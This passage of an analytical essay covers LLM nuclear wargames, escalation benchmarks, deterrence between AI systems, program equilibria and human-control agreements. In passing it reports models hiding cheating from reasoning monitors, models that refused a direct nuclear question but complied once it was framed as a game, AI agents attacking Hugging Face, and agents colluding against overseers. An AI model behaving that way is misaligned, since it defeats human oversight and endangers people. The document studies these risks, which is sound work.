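The written prompts also encouraged escalation. In the alliance scenario, each leader was told that backing down would make allies reconsider their commitments. The nuclear-attack scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." In another, leaders were reminded of the taboo against nuclear weapons but also told that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was national annihilation. Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a tool while playing State Beta's leader, which is less surprising given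 that this leader was supposed to be unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

The code for the deadline games may also have nudged the models towards nuclear use. In *Shall we play a game?*, a forum thread started by nick238, a commenter quotes a line, reportedly from that code, that calls nuclear options potentially "important strategic tools". The line is not among the scenario prompts in Payne's appendix, and a forum comment is weak evidence that the models saw it. If the line appeared only in the deadline games, that would be another reason to doubt that time pressure alone changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

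The rules cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude never chose all-out war, although the scoring would have rewarded it against any opponent that chose something less. The most plausible reading is that the rules rewarded escalation and made concessions pointless, while the models' training affected how far and how soon each escalated.

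Payne suspects RLHF explains GPT-5.2's restraint, because human raters tend to prefer cautious and diplomatic answers. GPT-4-Base's behaviour in the 2024 study is consistent with that. But Claude and Gemini were also trained to be less harmful, and Payne notes that outsiders cannot see enough of OpenAI's methods to confirm the explanation.

### An experiment that would separate the rules from the models

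Researchers could separate these influences by keeping the models and scenarios the same and changing the objective. One version of the game would use Payne's scoring. Another would allow a settlement, score it higher than a narrow victory, and deduct many points from both sides for any nuclear use. They would run each version with and without a deadline.

One full round would take 168 games to cover every combination of seven scenarios, two scoring rules, two time conditions and six pairings of the three models. Ten rounds would take 1,680 games, which is feasible, since Payne says models can play thousands. If nuclear use almost disappeared for every model under the second scoring rule, the original rule would be the main cause of that use. If one model kept using nuclear weapons even though this made it lose, its training would be the more likely cause.

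People should also play the same versions of the game. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether nuclear use in 20 of 21 games is high compared with human play. People who know that they are playing a game, and that a nuclear strike wins territory, might use nuclear weapons just as often.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, proliferation and non-proliferation. Each scenario asked what a particular state should do and offered a fixed set of answers. By changing the state and adding sentences to some scenarios, the researchers produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2,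 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent.

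These rates are far below Payne's, partly because a game gives a model many chances to cross the threshold. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If turns were independent, a model with a 1.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games. Payne's models crossed his tactical threshold in 64 to 86 per cent of appearances. The comparison is rough, because turns are not independent when crises build up over several of them, and the two studies mostly used different models. But the remaining gap is consistent with the scoring and back-and-forth of Payne's game having encouraged nuclear use.

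The benchmark's most useful finding for military users may be how inconsistent the models were. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the order of the answer options each time, which should not have changed a consistent model's choice. An officer who asked a model such a question only once would often get an answer that might change if the question were repeated.

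The choice of state also mattered. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. According to Elbaum and Panter, an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others found that models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Some difference between states may be sensible because their forces and options differ, but Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design whether it is.

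They also tested the effect of pressure by adding one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, three of the eight models made nuclear choices more often. GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline is therefore a reason to test other models under pressure, but it does not reliably predict how they will respond.

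Models varied most on escalation, where 27 of the 28 possible pairs differed significantly. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, so a buyer who tested models only on that question might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

### Instructions that reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users without technical training could reduce escalation. They reused the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model that had received little safety training and that they expected to escalate readily. Each action had a score, from −2 for peaceful moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran ten simulations for each change they tried.

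The first change lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The others were short additions to the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
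| Ask for private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Requiring the model to think about de-escalation before it acted reduced violent escalation by more than 80 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare, at about six across the ten baseline simulations. Telling the model what researchers know about escalation had much less effect.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because earlier studies used the models carelessly. Their results do show that a change of fewer than 50 words can make a large difference, at least to one small model, and support the view that much of the escalation in these games comes from the instructions.

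The experiment does not show whether restraint would put a state at a disadvantage. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. All eight countries also received the same instruction, so no restrained country faced an aggressive one. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back against opponents that did not, and it lost all four of its games. A commander who adds the de-escalation instruction to a planning aid cannot assume that the adversary has done the same.

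Changing the language of a prompt can also affect the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, and it wins if it launches them. Nine models faced the same decision in the tenth round after an identical history. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. This effect might be useful, but it is also worrying, because the language of a prompt should not affect whether a nuclear strike is a good idea.

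### What the critics say

Payne agrees that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The difference between Claude's 86 per cent and GPT-5.2's 64 per cent is three appearances out of 14, which could easily be chance. The inconsistent answers in the benchmark also suggest that a second tournament with the same models might go differently. GPT-5.2's shift under deadlines is large enough to take more seriously.

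Payne also expected newer versions to replace his models quickly, and said they might behave differently. He has some evidence that the differences between companies' models persist. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a simpler game about cooperation, he and a colleague found that Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's were excessively cooperative and Anthropic's was flexible. Those models were from an older generation, but he sees striking parallels between their behaviour and that of the models in his nuclear game. This suggests that a company's training has a lasting effect on how its models behave, though it is not enough to predict what the next model will do.

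A harder problem is that the models may have been playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model that takes part in a simulated nuclear war might behave quite differently if it had good reason to think its answer would affect a real one. Payne replies that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that he made the scenarios artificial on purpose. That is a fair defence of running the games, but it does not show that a model would behave the same way outside one.

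The most detailed criticism comes from Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, a War on the Rocks article. They argue that treating these exercises as wargames is a category error, because wargames exist to study how people make decisions. In their view, games between language models provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

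They are also unsurprised that the models escalate. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less of it explains how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn an exaggerated version of nuclear resolve.

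Payne anticipates part of this argument. He writes that some historical grounding is useful, but that the models should have behaved alike if Cold War cues had determined the results. Instead they behaved very differently with the same profiles and scenarios, and kept their styles when they switched sides. This is a good answer to the claim that the training text explains everything, but a weaker one to the claim that it explains what the models had in common, such as their readiness to discuss nuclear weapons as ordinary tools of policy.

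The criticism is a stronger objection to Payne's claim that his results support the theories of Schelling and others. The models had probably read those theories, so it is not surprising that they wrote about credibility and resolve. But evidence about language models is what is needed to learn how AI systems behave, and Panda and Reddie accept that the games can provide it. They also wrongly describe Payne as suggesting that RLHF causes escalation, when he thinks it made GPT-5.2 more restrained.

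RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other AI simulations, in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage, and decisive victories were rare. Every contest in Payne's tournament, by contrast, had a winner. His scoring made that likely, which is another sign that a game's design strongly affects its outcome.

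### Advisers and weapons

The studies are most relevant to language models that advise people. A staff officer who asks a planning aid for options is doing something close to what Jensen and colleagues did. Their results suggest that the officer should ask more than once, shuffle the options, and compare models. Payne's results suggest asking both with and without the deadline, since mentioning it could change the recommendation. The officer could also give the model Elbaum and Panter's instruction to consider de-escalation first, if someone has checked how it affects that model.

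Armed forces may also use models as opponents in exercises. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examines whether an AI system can play a realistic adversary in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. If such an opponent escalates because of how its designers wrote the rules, officers may form a false idea of what a real adversary would do. If it never makes concessions, they could learn that offering a way out is useless.

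None of these experiments measured how a model's advice affects the person who receives it. A leader might reject every nuclear recommendation, or accept a milder proposal that looked reasonable only because the others were so extreme. Finding out would require an experiment in which human decision-makers worked with different models, or with none.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about weapons already in service. A missile-defence system or a drone's guidance software classifies objects and selects actions within a narrow task. It does not read a description of a crisis and choose between sanctions and a nuclear strike. Payne's 86 per cent therefore does not estimate how often such a weapon would fire when it should not, and Elbaum and Panter's instructions would not affect software that takes no written prompts. A cyber agent built on a language model is more like the models tested,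 since its owner gives it written instructions and it can plan over many steps. But it would choose which computers to attack, and the July intrusion is better evidence of how it might do that than any choice from a list of 30 options.

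## Whether adversaries can understand each other's systems

OpenAI had to search its old training records and bring in outside investigators to work out why its own agents attacked Hugging Face. A rival government trying to deter such a system would start with far less information. Classical deterrence assumes that the recipient of a threat reads signals roughly as the sender meant them. The sender also has to know enough about the recipient to pick a signal that will work.

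RAND notes that deterrence has so far meant people trying to dissuade other people. Once trained models interpret events for both sides, signals may also pass from person to machine, machine to person, or machine to machine. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A captain who slows her ship to show that she is waiting for talks needs someone on the other side to understand why she slowed down. A model trained to spot attacks may register only that a warship has stayed in the area.

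### Four kinds of understanding

"Mutual understanding" can mean at least four things. Suppose state A regularly meets unmanned patrol boats that belong to state B.

| Kind of understanding | What A would have |
|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | A good forecast of what the boats will do if a ship comes within five kilometres |
| Knowing the objective | Knowledge of what the boats pursue, from which A could work out their behaviour in a situation nobody has seen |
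| Knowing that B knows A's objective | Confidence that B will not mistake A's ships for an attack force |
| Verification | Evidence for any of these that A can check without taking B's word |

Deterrence requires only that an adversary can predict what a system will do. A captain can avoid a minefield knowing only that mines explode. For a threat of punishment to work, the adversary must predict that retaliation will follow an attack and that it will not follow restraint. Both predictions have to hold in a crisis, and crises are rare, so the adversary has few past cases to base them on.

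Knowing the objective helps fill that gap, and rough knowledge may be enough. American planners did not have to decide whether Soviet leaders cared more about spreading communism or staying in power, because either aim gave those leaders a reason to keep Moscow intact.

The third kind of understanding matters most when both sides fear a surprise attack. Even if A and B both want peace and know this about each other, A may suspect that B expects an attack and fear that B will strike first to avoid being struck. Schelling analysed this spiral for human leaders. It can arise without a hostile objective on either side, so A cannot escape it just by learning what B wants.

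Deterrence can work without verification. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other for years before satellites let them count each other's missiles. Verification matters more for treaties, because the parties want to catch cheating early.

### How well human rivals have done

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described mistakes that leaders repeatedly make when judging their rivals. Leaders fit new information to what they already believe. They tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. A government that means no harm also tends to assume that its rival can see this, so it takes the rival's defensive preparations as a sign of hostility.

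The tendency to see a plan behind an adversary's actions is a particular problem for AI-enabled systems. If B's boats ram a ship because of a gap in their objective, A will probably assume that B intended it. The language models in Payne's nuclear game also treated each other's accidents as deliberate.

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, which tried to replace guesswork about Western intentions with indicators. Officers in Western capitals had to report on possible signs of preparation for a surprise attack, such as the number of lit windows in defence ministries at night or the activity of blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that many colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because their superiors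 in Moscow wanted them.

According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a related computer model combined some 40,000 weighted items into a single score for Soviet strength, with American strength fixed at 100. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45. The model could at best show that the United States was getting relatively stronger. It could not have shown whether Washington intended to attack, even with more items.

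In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war, but a 1990 review found that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without realising it. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles, using Eastern bloc archives, argued that there had been no war scare. In 2021 the State Department published documents that described the air alert as including preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

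Historians with access to some of the archives still disagree about whether Soviet leaders were frightened. Either way, no war followed, which suggests that deterrence can survive a good deal of misunderstanding, though some of that may have been luck. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Germany, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one in response, without knowing what Soviet leaders were thinking. A system with a fixed rule for matching alerts would have raised the American alert level.

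### What Russia means by deterrence

Governments can also misread each other when they use the same word differently. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that this has happened with "deterrence". The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence mostly means threatening to respond if an adversary acts, while the Russian idea also includes acting early to limit what the adversary can do. It applies in both peacetime and war, and covers diplomacy, information operations and conventional strikes as well as nuclear weapons.

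Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation. If a Western government asked Moscow to clarify a threshold, it might therefore take a refusal as a sign of aggressive plans, when Russia meant the vagueness to deter.

Zatsepina gives an example of a misreading that involved no AI. Western analysts have claimed that Russia plans to use low-yield nuclear weapons because the United States would have no suitable way to respond. She cites two specialists, Kofman and Fink, who find no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. They say Russian planners expect American restraint because a regional war would be far from the United States and matter less to it.

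Developers could build this kind of mistake into a warning system. Suppose Russia moves missiles forward to discourage NATO from intervening in a local war. If the developers of a Western model labelled similar deployments in the past as preparation for attack, the model will label this one the same way. Russian officials may have similar tools. In 2021, experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre called for a system similar to what the KGB wanted in 1981. AI would analyse the changing political and military situation to support decisions on nuclear forces, and officials would make the final choice.

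Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She cites scholars who think AI could help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, but she replies that such benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. Those conditions seem too strong for some uses. An analyst in Brussels can ask a language model to compare Russian and English doctrine in the original languages without Moscow's agreement. The answer might be wrong, but the analyst would at least have considered how the doctrines differ.

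### The argument that adversaries cannot understand each other's systems

The pessimistic argument starts with a system's owner, who knows the intended and specified objectives but may not know the learned one. A spy who stole every document about B's patrol boats would learn what B's engineers rewarded but could still be wrong about what the boats will do. Governments have never fully understood their own officials either, but they can at least question them.

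A's next option is to infer the objective from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good. An observer therefore needs a further rule to choose between explanations.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour is even harder if the agent may make mistakes. Its behaviour then depends on both its objective and how it pursues that objective, and different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. A boat that turns away at five kilometres might be trying to avoid a fight, or it might be trying to start one and failing. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple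 as the correct one. The observer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

People make assumptions about what others want, and these usually work because people are alike. An American officer could assume that a Soviet officer did not want to die. It is less clear what an officer can assume about a trained model, although one that learned from human writing is probably easier to predict than one that learned only from radar tracks.

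These two results matter less for deterrence than they first appear to. Both hold even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, but an adversary who knew that would not need to know the objective. A's practical difficulty is that it sees the boats only in peacetime.

Suppose B's boats either attack or withdraw when they meet foreign craft, and n is the number of foreign craft nearby. B might have either of two systems, both of which score withdrawing as zero. System X scores attacking as −n because it counts the losses it would suffer in a fight. System Y scores attacking as n − 5 because it counts the craft it could hit and subtracts 5 as a penalty for starting a fight.

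| Foreign craft nearby (n) | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, withdraws | −4, withdraws |
| 3 | −3, withdraws | −2, withdraws |
| 12 | −12, withdraws | +7, attacks |

A has watched 400 encounters, each involving at most three craft, and the boats withdrew every time. If A first thought X was 90 per cent likely, it should still think so, because the boats were equally likely to withdraw under either system. Another 4,000 encounters of the same size would not change that estimate.

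In a crisis, A considers sending 12 ships as a show of strength. This would work very well if B has system X, which is more likely to withdraw when it faces a larger force, but it would start a battle if B has system Y. A could find out which system B has by sending six ships, but that is the provocation it wants to avoid.

States may also conceal how their systems weigh threats, because publishing this would help rivals manipulate those systems. Zatsepina describes a Russian tradition called reflexive control, which means shaping what an adversary perceives so that its own reasoning leads it to the decision Russia wants. This requires a close understanding of how the adversary decides. B might therefore have good reason to fear being understood, though it still has to tell its rivals what would bring retaliation.

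Finally, the systems change, and the Pentagon, for example, wants newly released models in service quickly. If an adversary needs three months to learn how a model behaves and the owner replaces it every month, the adversary's findings will always describe a version no longer in service. Some behaviors may carry over between versions, but the adversary can hardly tell from outside whether an update has removed a dangerous behavior or added one.

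Together, these premises make a reasonable case that watching a rival's systems from outside, however patiently, will not reveal what those systems would do in a crisis. They do not show that understanding is impossible.

### What an owner can do with a machine

A government can run a model through 10,000 simulated crises and then erase its memory of them, which it cannot do with a president. B's engineers could discover the difference between X and Y in an afternoon by simulating an encounter with 12 craft. If 10,000 varied simulations produced no attack, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the attack rate was below 0.03 per cent in conditions like those they tested.

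Engineers can also copy a model, change one detail at a time and see what alters its choice. They can examine its internal workings, whereas a leader's biographers have to rely on letters and diaries. A rival that stole a working copy could run the same tests, but it would also need the orders, data and settings the owner would use in war.

The optimistic case is therefore strong for owners, but it applies to an adversary only if the owner shares the results and the adversary believes them. Computer scientists have examined the extreme version, in which both sides share everything.

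### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined a game in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. His solution to the prisoner's dilemma was a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

The choice between cautious and aggressive systems was a prisoner's dilemma. Each side received 0 if both were cautious and −2 if both were aggressive, while a lone aggressor gained 2 and its rival lost 4. Suppose both states submit Tennenholtz's program, with caution as cooperation. The two texts match, so both programs choose caution and each state gets 0. If one state changes its program to exploit the other, the texts no longer match, so the other state's program chooses aggression and the cheating state gets −2 at best. Neither state gains by cheating,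 even though they play only once.

Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it. Some of these outcomes are unattractive. In the same game, A could be aggressive half the time while B is always cautious. A would average 1 and B would average −2, which is no worse for B than mutual aggression. Mutual transparency therefore makes peace possible but does not ensure that it is fair, and mutual aggression remains an equilibrium.

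Under the exact-copy rule, A's program defects if B's engineers add a space or rename a variable, even though B's system would have behaved identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria based on this rule very brittle. They study programs that run their opponents' code instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act alike receive the same treatment.

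Simulation can continue forever if A's program simulates B's and B's simulates A's. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and does what it would do. If the program skips the simulation 5 per cent of the time, a chain of such simulations ends after about 20 steps on average.

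Another approach is for a program to defect unless it can prove, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs can each find the proof and cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers the approach hopeless in practice for an arbitrary program that an adversary has written. In one open tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

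### Why the results do not transfer to secret weapons

Tennenholtz's players hand their programs to a computer that runs exactly those programs. Navies A and B have no such computer, so B could show A one model and load another onto its boats. A would have to inspect every boat to be sure it carried the model B had shown.

Unlike with a short program, nobody can read the billions of numbers in a large neural network and tell what it would do with 12 ships nearby. Its choice also depends on orders and sensor data that will not exist until the crisis. Sharing the numbers to prove that B's boats were safe would make the boats more vulnerable, because a rival could search for inputs that fool the network.

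Partial access is more realistic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading programs has no benefit if each player can change its program's behaviour without changing what the other observes. The only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are then those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

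In black-box testing, an inspector tries some inputs and sees the results without looking inside the system. The owner can change how the system responds to untested inputs and still pass every test. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the system cannot tell a test from real use. The patrol boats have the same problem even if nobody cheats, because X and Y both pass when the test is an encounter with three craft.

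Using a set of eight simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much each program could learn about its opponent and how confident it had to be that the opponent was suitable before cooperating. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the program's information removed. When programs compared behaviour and required 50 per cent confidence, full cooperation became stable once transparency reached 14 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, the threshold was 48 per cent, and programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

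This is discouraging for nuclear forces, because a government that stands to lose its cities will want to be very sure. The experiment also gave programs a list of the eight possible opponents, while no government has a complete list of what its rival might have built. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between their small programs and large neural networks.

They also worried about the opposite danger, that AI agents would cooperate with each other against the people overseeing them, and they treated such cooperation as collusion. Two rival navies might welcome boats that reliably avoid fighting each other, but not if the boats also stopped following orders.

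### Language models as readers

Language models make it more practical to read a rival's program, since they can judge its code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84 per cent when they scrambled almost every name in the code. The models were less accurate about programs that acted partly at random.

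These are good scores, but the question was about behaviour towards a friendly opponent, and patrol systems X and Y would both have passed as peaceful. A military analyst would want to know how a program responds to pressure. The programs were also short and written in readable code.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games and could read its opponent's previous program before each new round. Agents instructed to deceive wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent and used most of the feints, but their payoffs were not much better than their opponents'. The programs themselves inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents adapted to what they had already seen, which worked well enough in a game with fixed rules.

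In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could dominate a population in the long run. In the other game, in which players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that they assumed perfect transparency and tested only these two games.

In Glass, each player wrote its strategy in ordinary language instead of code. A language model read both strategies and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money or keep it. The nine strategies made 81 pairings. The top-scoring strategy shared only with players that would share with it. Always keeping the money scored lowest, and always sharing scored second lowest. Two other language models agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

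Military doctrine is also written in ordinary language, so this looks closer to what states could exchange. But the judge carried out whatever the document said, so no player could write one thing and do another. Players also lost little by being generous, because receiving one share made up for giving away about five.

In Glass's game, when two players each promise to share if the other would, their promises are equally consistent with both sharing and both refusing. The judge picked sharing, and Glass attributes that outcome to the judge, not to the strategies. Two governments that each promise to hold fire if the other does are in the same position but have no judge to choose the outcome. Whether they end up at peace depends on what each expects of the other, which is the third kind of understanding.

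### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a kind of evidence that no government has had about a foreign leader. In 2026, METR and AISI both used this written reasoning to find out what misbehaving agents had noticed.

However, a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. OpenAI reported the same year that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. These models are now old, and newer ones may omit more or less. OpenAI's result will probably stay relevant longer, because it shows that a developer can make written reasoning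 less reliable as evidence by training on it.

The amount of text is another limit, because a developer with more than people can read will usually need a model's help to review it. METR had to rely on one of the models it was investigating. Some military systems, such as a drone's guidance software, do not write out their reasoning at all.

An adversary would have difficulty getting a system's written reasoning and trusting it. If one of B's systems attacked A against B's wishes, B could send A the system's reasoning to show that nobody had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would also send a transcript, one it had forged, so the transcript alone would not prove B's claim.

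### What players did when a rival's AI was unknown

Governments may therefore have to act in a crisis without knowing much about the systems they face. The CSIS games of early 2023 tested how people respond to that uncertainty. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a nuclear state called Green. Its rival, Purple, also had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability, and was in dispute with Green's ally, Orange.

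Players were randomly assigned to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI systems but not how it used them. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which CSIS had fixed in advance. Purple started a crisis, then fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, and finally launched large conventional strikes that also hit Green's early-warning radars.

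| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Mildest responses chosen in the first round** | 10 | 4 |
| **Mid-range responses chosen in the first round** | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| **Preferred military target** | systems that support decisions | weapons |
| **Response to the large strikes** | limited strikes | stronger strikes, still conventional |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. In the first round, the average severity of the responses did not differ significantly between the groups, and most players in both combined diplomatic, economic and other measures. The groups also did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Players who did not know about Purple's AI argued that a stronger attack would make up for what they were missing and end the fighting sooner.

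CSIS concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely, but only once conventional fighting has begun. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. With six comparisons and the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one difference even if none were real. Players also discussed the crisis with their group, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

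The two groups may have differed in more than knowledge. CSIS describes the first group's situation as one in which AI capabilities were "known and balanced", so those players may have been calmer because they thought Purple had no advantage. A third group that knew Purple was ahead would have helped to separate the effect of knowing Purple's capabilities from the effect of believing the two sides were balanced. CSIS recommends testing more levels of capability.

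Even the informed players in the game had only an estimate of how much AI Purple used. They did not learn what objectives Purple's systems had or how those systems would behave under attack. If the estimate alone made players more measured, better information might make them more so. But it could also alarm them if it showed that Purple had boats like system Y.

Players in both groups tried to learn more by sending extra surveillance aircraft and other sensors towards the crisis. Some players with the estimate worried that Purple's warning systems could not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They reassured themselves that because wars are rare, a model trained on past deployments should treat more surveillance as routine. That reasoning depends on the training data, and a warning system that always predicted peace would also miss a real attack. Players without the estimate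 thought Purple might send forces in response, but most decided the information was worth the risk.

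## Agreements that do not require knowing the other side's objectives

Rivals can agree on what a system may do, where it may go and who has to approve its actions, even if they do not know its objectives. In the patrol-boat example, state A could not tell whether B's boats avoided fights or would attack a large enough group of ships. If both navies keep unmanned boats at least 60 kilometres from foreign warships, A no longer needs to know, because B's boats would not get close enough to fight in either case.

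To judge such a measure, it helps to ask which failure it addresses, whether a rival can see compliance, and what a cheater gains. The last two are connected. Suppose a state that secretly breaks a limit gains 4 if nobody notices and loses 6 if somebody does. Cheating then benefits it on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. If the gain is only 0.3, cheating stops benefiting it once that chance exceeds about 5 per cent. A limit can therefore last either because breaches are easy to see or because a cheater gains little from them.

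### Human control of nuclear launch

Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement to keep nuclear use under human control, which is meant to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake, depends on the second reason. A rival cannot see whether an officer or a program will send the launch order, so it would probably never notice a breach. But as Horowitz argues, a state that expects its missiles to survive an attack has little to gain from automating their launch. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves. That makes the promise easier to believe, but it also suggests that the agreement changed little.

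In late 2025 more than 100 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia, whose support matters most, voted against it. The resolution was not binding, and voting against it does not show that either state wants machines to launch missiles.

After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had reached a broader understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.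 The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

That comparison comes from Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report that also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the war with Iran. An officer who spent one minute on each target would need nearly six hours a day. Operators could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, which would require eleven officers working eight-hour shifts. Approving only the whole operation would also involve a human, but it might take one officer an afternoon.

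Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Negotiators would need these to decide which human approvals are worth insisting on.

### The Political Declaration

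The United States had already launched a broader set of promises in 2023, the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses of military AI. Armed forces should test each system for clearly defined tasks, train its users to avoid automation bias, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

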